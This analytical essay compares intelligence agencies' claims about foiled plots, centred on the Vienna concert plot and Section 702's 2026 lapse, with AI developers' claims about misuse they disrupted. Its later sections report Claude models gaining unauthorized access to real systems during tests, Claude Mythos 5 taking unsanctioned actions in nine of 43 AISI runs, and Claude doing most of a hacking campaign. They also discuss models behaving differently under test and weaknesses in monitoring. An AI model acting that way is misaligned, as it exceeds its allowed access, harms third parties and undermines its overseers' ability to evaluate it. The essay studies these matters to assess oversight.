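On November 23, 2026, David Barnea, who led the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad at the time of the plot, claimed a large share of the credit for Israel at a Jerusalem conference on relations between Israel and Europe. According to Goldberg (2026), in *Barnea reveals how Mossad foiled mass attack at concert in Vienna*, Israeli intelligence played a key role in stopping an attack that could have killed hundreds of young Europeans. Barnea said the first warning came from Austria. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-Mossad head*, the Mossad then analyzed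 the information, uncovered the jihadist network and helped to secure the arrests.

Barnea said the warning came from the Austrians, who said it came from abroad. Both statements can be true if a foreign service warned Austria and Austria then told the Mossad. The US claim also fits if the foreign service was American and had found the plot through Section 702. In that version, the Austrians made the arrests and the Mossad helped to identify the people involved.

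That sequence is plausible, but no published account confirms it. The claims about who identified the plotters are harder to reconcile, because the US vignette credits Section 702 with enabling the police to identify them, while Barnea credits the Mossad. Each service may have identified different people, or one may be overstating its role. Both had reasons to emphasize their roles, since the US agencies were asking Congress to renew Section 702 and Barnea was speaking to members of the European Parliament about what Israel had done for Europe.

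Every service may also have been indispensable. In the three-source example, removing one source made little difference because the others could do its work. In Vienna, the arrests may have required the Mossad's analysis, and the analysis may have required the original tip. If so, each service could truthfully say that the attack would have gone ahead without its help, and adding up their claims would count one foiled plot as three.

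The plot itself is in much less doubt. Police arrested the main suspect, whom Austrian media call Beran A., a few days before the concerts, and the authorities canceled all three. He had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State and admitted planning the attack. Prosecutors said he wanted to kill as many people as possible with explosives and knives. He pleaded guilty to terrorism-related offenses and received a 15-year sentence, which was not yet final in November 2026. News.at dates the sentence to May 2026 and The Jerusalem Post dates it to November. The May date is more likely to be right because News.at is an Austrian agency reporting on an Austrian court.

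The conviction supports the claim that the authorities stopped a real plot, and that claim is much stronger here than in Ouazzani's case. The conviction does not show what Section 702 contributed. That depends on whether the tip to Austria came from the United States, whether the NSA got its information from a Section 702 target, and whether it could have collected the same messages under Executive Order 12333. The vignette may well be accurate, but the public evidence for it is still a description written by the agencies that wanted the law renewed.

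### The lapse of June 12

Congress let Section 702 lapse amid a dispute over who would lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, not because it had decided that the program did not work. After Congress postponed the April deadline until June, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to lead the office. Democrats who might otherwise have voted to renew the law refused. On June 11 the House considered a last-minute extension. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* said the uproar over Pulte could doom it.

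By then, Trump had named Jay Clayton for the post, but Democrats also wanted a promise that Pulte would not run the office even temporarily, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *House vote puts Section 702 on brink of lapse*. They did not get that promise in time, and the law lapsed at the end of the next day.

CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reports that lawmakers had long warned that a lapse would be dangerous, though there was disagreement about its practical effects. In November, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that further delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad.

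So far nothing has tested these warnings, because companies must still hand over messages under the certification that the FISA court approved in March 2026. The court's order is secret, but the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, has calculated that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the same date.

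Because the NSA was still collecting during these months, an attack would not show that the lapse had caused deaths, and the absence of one would not show that the country could do without Section 702. Even if collection ended in March, attacks are so rare that a year or two without the program would provide little evidence of its effect on their number.

A shutdown would better test the figures on use. About a quarter of the NSA's reports include Section 702 information. If the agency then produced nearly a quarter fewer reports, and the remaining reports were less informative, this would be good evidence that other sources could not replace the program. If the number of reports hardly changed and officials saw little decline in quality, much of the information had probably been available elsewhere. The agencies could make that comparison within months, though they would have to let outsiders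 check it.

### Renewal through the defense bill

In November 2026, supporters of Section 702 were trying to renew it before the new Congress met. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and reformers expected to have more influence. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the plan was to attach renewal to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress usually treats as essential.

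Jim Himes, by 2026 the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and in line to become its chairman, also wanted to act quickly. He warned that waiting until the first quarter of 2027 would produce "a very different 702". In 2013 he had pressed Alexander to say how many attacks would have occurred without the phone program. His positions may be consistent, since the evidence for Section 702 has always been much better than the evidence for the phone program. But his warning was about the terms on which Congress would renew the law, and the evidence that Section 702 finds foreign plotters does not show that searches for Americans should continue without a warrant requirement.

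Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups urged Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill, calling its addition without adequate debate "a serious procedural and substantive failure". One of the groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made the same case in Guariglia's *EFF to Congress* (2026), which described the program as only months from truly shutting down. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) also covered the campaign.

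On November 30, Congress had still not finished the defense bill and had less than three weeks of work scheduled before the end of the session, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described as open whether the final text would renew Section 702 and whether it would require a warrant to search the data for Americans. If Congress does not act by March, the government could ask the FISA court for a new certification, but the law would already have lapsed.

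## AI developers' reports of harms they averted

AI developers now make claims that resemble the NSA's. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, regularly announce that they have disrupted hackers, scammers and propagandists who were using their models. Anthropic also publishes assessments concluding that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. The developers, their reviewers and their critics do not appear to have compared these claims with the dispute over surveillance. But both sets of claims concern averted harms, which the claimant says would have happened without its action, and the same four questions apply to both.

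### What the companies count

AI developers count different things in different publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), in the same series, instead lists eight case studies: three on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on what OpenAI calls virtual targeting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers "operations" that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For a separate study of cyberattacks, Anthropic used 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

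Nobody can add these figures together or compare them, because one person may hold several accounts and a network may use dozens. The 832 accounts are also only some of those that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity that year. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026), they are the ones where Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. That selection suits a study of techniques, but the number is weak evidence of how much crime the bans prevented.

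Anthropic's September cases cover seven areas of harm, ranging from biological misuse to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Distillation may affect national security, but it most obviously harms Anthropic. A total that included both biological misuse and distillation would have the same problem as the official count of 54, which mixed bomb plots with money transfers.

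Anthropic wrote that in each case it had disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A company can do all of this after the damage is done, so disrupting an operation does not necessarily mean preventing harm. CyberScoop reported that the disrupted operations included breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters and a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations. Closing the hackers' accounts could not undo a breach, though it may have protected their next victims.

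A ban may also do little to stop the people behind an account, who can often switch to other tools. OpenAI's October report described a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the web page introducing the February edition, that such groups may use different models at different points in their work, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

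The October report also described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that had tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient. If OpenAI had not noticed and banned it, the network would have kept cheating people with ChatGPT's help, and it could presumably keep doing so without ChatGPT after the ban. Under the but-for test, the averted harm is the difference between these two outcomes, which may be small even if the scam is large.

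Outsiders can check some of these accounts better than others. When an influence operation posts on social media, researchers can look for the posts and see whether anybody read them. They cannot check a user's conversation with a chatbot, because only the company has it. In most cases, readers get the company's own summary of an operation it chose, much as the intelligence agencies supplied their own vignettes to the oversight board's staff in 2026.

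The companies use these cases to defend their wider record. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic who thought the company was not living up to its principles. His reply, reprinted in the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including its strict filtering of biological questions. Amodei justified the filtering partly by saying that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for bioweapons, and cited the September report.

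The word "potential" matters as much here as it did when Alexander spoke of "potential terrorist events". A potential attempt could be a serious effort by someone whose intentions Anthropic could not prove, or a legitimate biologist asking alarming questions. Amodei at least kept the qualification, which many politicians dropped in 2013. He also had a second reason for the filter that did not depend on these cases. Anthropic had seen worrying results in what he called uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work. If a model can give real help, a filter may be worthwhile even if nobody has yet tried to use the model to build a weapon.

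### The espionage campaign of 2025

Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's best-known success more than any of its others. In November 2025 the company announced that it had disrupted a cyberespionage campaign in which Claude had done most of the work. Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

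The most striking claim was that AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people making only a few important decisions in each attack. AI CERTs, the website of a company that sells AI training, later repeated this as "up to 90 percent of tactical steps". Even if the estimate is accurate, people may still have determined most of the outcome. In an attack with 100 steps, for example, they might carry out only ten, but those ten could include choosing the target and deciding what to steal. Like the share of the president's daily briefings that contain Section 702 information, the figure measures only how much a tool was used.

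AI CERTs noted that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that let other defenders search their systems for the same intruders. Security companies routinely include them in reports on hacking groups. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that the hackers could have got such good results from a model that often frustrated everyone else.

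Anthropic's announcement supported some of this skepticism. The company wrote that Claude had sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secret information that was actually public, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also corrected its first version, which had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Only Anthropic had the records needed to find the mistake. The company does not appear to have published the indicators that Beaumont wanted.

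Tentler's objection is weaker now than it was in 2025. Claude models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests that went wrong, so it is no longer hard to believe that one could carry out much of an attack. These incidents make the account of GTG-1002 more plausible, but they do not show who the hackers were or how much help they needed. They also do not weaken Beaumont's complaint.

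It is reasonable to believe that the campaign was real. Anthropic was admitting that spies had used its product to break into several organizations, which a company would not obviously invent. The admission did have some commercial value because it advertised Claude's capabilities, and critics suspected marketing. But Anthropic had told the affected organizations and the authorities, who could have contradicted a false story.

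The claim that Anthropic stopped the campaign is harder to assess. The bans came too late for the organizations the hackers had already entered. For the others, the claim depends on whether the group would have succeeded with more time, and whether it continued with another model or with conventional tools, both of which a state-sponsored group would probably have had.

The but-for test is also ambiguous here in a way it was not for the NSA, because Anthropic was stopping misuse of its own product. Its monitoring may well have stopped attacks that would have happened if nobody had been watching the accounts. Without Claude, however, there might have been fewer attacks, or the same attacks with more human labor. Anthropic can fairly take credit for its monitoring compared with having none, as long as readers do not mistake this for the net effect of its business on security.

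### Why the risk is low

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that a catastrophe is unlikely, rather than listing harms it stopped. One danger they cover is misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second such report, noted that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

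Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divided its argument on misalignment into eight claims. Several concern the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Two concern what would happen if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considered catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it knew about the misalignment or if the misalignment appeared only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment was pervasive and unknown. Separating the claims is better than giving a rating alone because a reviewer can accept one claim and reject another.

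Three researchers at METR, an independent organization that evaluates the risks of AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim of low risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

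If the risk is low mainly because models cannot do much harm, a low rating is poor evidence that the safeguards work, and it could change quickly as the models improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 0.1 percent chance of being both able and inclined to cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that the safeguards would stop half of such attempts. The remaining risk is 0.05 percent, but without safeguards it would be 0.1 percent, which most people would still call low. If a more capable model raised the first figure to 10 percent, the same safeguards would leave a risk of 5 percent.

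For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Similarly, people who could read the secret cases from the phone program were less impressed than those who relied on officials' public statements.

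The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on the document Anthropic had written, so the reviewers could judge the company's evidence but not gather their own. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers said its feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Readers have some reason to believe this, since the published review was not very flattering to Anthropic.

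METR got much more access for its next two publications, which came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much. Anthropic supplied a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models that existed on July 15. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set to give warning before the danger became serious.

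The public saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The company said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. The Board handled secret cases in a similar way, and this is probably the best arrangement available when publication could do harm. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly support more than one interpretation.

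Reviewers can also make too much of a quiet period. In February 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR based its confidence that the risk was low partly on the model having been in use for some weeks without a major incident. By the method used earlier for the phone program, four weeks without an incident would rule out only rates above about three in four weeks, or 39 a year, at the 95 percent level. METR also had other evidence, including its own measurements of what the model could do.

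### What six weeks of delay is worth

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to improve security and alignment. Parekh (2026) noted in a newsletter post in *AI* that the delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January.

The next day, the AI Futures Project, an outside group that forecasts AI progress with a mathematical model, published an estimate of the delay's effect. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so the company could start training later with better methods and make up most of the lost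 time.

Using the same model, Lifland projected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's commitments. The company said it would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If it did so throughout the coming period of rapid progress, Lifland projected that the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland projected would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The projections for the legal requirement assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland called a generous assumption.

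| Measure | Length | Median delay that Lifland projected |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed pretraining | At least six weeks | Two to three days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting period, adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | 14 days for each new frontier model | About two weeks for automated AI research, four weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period, proposed as law | 60 to 90 days | About two months for automated AI research, three and a half to five months for nearly all white-collar work |

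These are but-for estimates, which nobody managed to produce for most of the NSA's 54 cases. They come from outsiders, and Lifland stated the assumptions, so another forecaster could change one and see how the estimates change. But nobody can observe outcomes both with and without each measure. Lifland emphasized that the figures for the longer waiting period were the medians of wide distributions, and the estimates depend heavily on how the model represents AI research. The group also has a strong view that AI research and development should be paused as soon as possible.

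The estimate of two or three days also leaves out part of the delay's value. Amodei said the aim was to improve security and alignment, so most of the benefit would come from the work done during those six weeks. Measuring that benefit would require knowing which weaknesses Anthropic fixed and whether it would have fixed them anyway. The estimate does show that a six-week pause would not postpone dangerous AI by six weeks.

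### Failures in the same period

Anthropic has published more about its failures than the NSA ever has about its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake left it connected to the real internet.

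Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting files to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had known about it when METR reviewed that model's risks in February. It happened in a test rather than in ordinary use, but it is a good example of a serious failure that was recorded but went unread. It also suggests that preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems.

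Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and asked Claude to review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, although the company relied on one of its own models to find misbehavior by others.

The choice of denominator can make such numbers look alarming or trivial. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from situations where such an incident could hardly have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 test runs, or 21 percent. The runs were conducted by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government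 body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off. None of these rates applies to ordinary users. The last is the most informative because it shows how often the model misbehaved when it had a clear opportunity.

According to the blog post on the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Any claim about what the filters prevented during those months would also have needed correcting.

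Some laws now require developers to report failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

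These laws will give regulators a better record of what went wrong, but they do not require companies to prove that they prevented anything. California's definition mainly concerns deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a company could miss many scams or influence operations without having to report any of them. The public will see only anonymized summaries of the reports California receives. Amodei has proposed going further by requiring companies to publicly disclose serious incidents they attribute to a new frontier model. Lifland, who disagreed with much of the rest of Amodei's essay, supported this proposal.

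### What a checkable claim states

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they do not make standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The dispute over the NSA's 54 cases suggests what a claim about averted harm would need to include:

- The unit counted, such as accounts, people, groups or attacks, and how many of each there were.
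- The stage that each case had reached when the company acted. A vague plan, an attempt and a successful break-in should not appear in one total.
- What else would have stopped it, including other companies' safeguards, the police and the attacker's own incompetence, and whether the attacker could have carried on with another tool.
- The failures in the same period, with the number of cases or tests in which one could have occurred.
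- Who read the full file, who chose what they read, and whether the company could veto or redact their findings.

Such a statement could be short, as in this invented example. A company might report that in six months it banned 300 accounts belonging to 20 hacking groups. Twelve groups had not yet attacked anyone, five had tried and failed, and three had broken into a victim's systems. At least six of the 20 later returned or moved to another model. Over the same period, victims and other companies told it about four groups it had missed. An outside evaluator read the files on all 24 groups, chose which ones to investigate further, and disagreed with the company about two.

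This would still not settle how many attacks the company prevented. But readers could see that the number was not 20, and that three of the groups had already succeeded. Journalists would also find it harder to turn the statement into "20 cyberattacks thwarted". Companies will find the third item hardest to supply, as the intelligence agencies did, but admitting that they don't know would be more useful than saying nothing.

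Jurkovic and colleagues' review comes closest to meeting the last item because it explains what the reviewers read and what Anthropic could have removed. The GTG-1002 announcement does well on the first two items because Anthropic gave an approximate number of targets and admitted that some attacks had succeeded. It does poorly on who checked the claims.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is that developers can experiment. Nobody could rerun the autumn of 2009 without the phone program to see whether Zazi reached the subway, but a developer can give a model the same task many times with a safeguard on and with it off. In AISI's test, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. If another 43 runs with the safeguards on had produced two such cases, the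 tester could estimate that the safeguards prevented about seven in every 43 runs. This method applies the but-for test with an actual comparison group and doesn't require a list of past successes.

Testers can also attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses. METR did this with OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A developer that can run such tests has less excuse than the NSA for relying on anecdotes.

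Experiments have limits. A criminal who fails once can try something the testers did not think of. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in its risk report and warns that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra made the related point that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks companies publish. No one can run a realistic trial of a catastrophe. Tests therefore measure common failures best, but the strongest claims about averted harm usually concern rare ones.

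AI developers' incentives also differ from the NSA's. The NSA was defending a legal power and had a strong reason to make its program look productive. A developer that reports many attempts at misuse also reveals how attractive its product is to criminals, which could lead it to exaggerate or to stay quiet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom, and said that Anthropic wanted companies to compete on safety. If that works, companies will have better safeguards but also a stronger motive to overstate them. Benton (2026), who was leaving Anthropic to join METR, was more pessimistic, writing in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Investors now have a stake too. Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose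 about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the training delay and the waiting period.

AI developers also have more control over what they disclose than the NSA did. Much of what the NSA knew was classified, so its officials could not legally publish it at will. A developer has to protect its users' privacy and may have good reasons to hide its methods from attackers and competitors, but it decides most of this for itself. It can admit an outside evaluator without waiting for Congress, and it can also refuse or set the terms. The Board had a legal right to see the agencies' files, whereas METR sees only what a company agrees to show it. Amodei has proposed requiring all frontier developers to admit outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.
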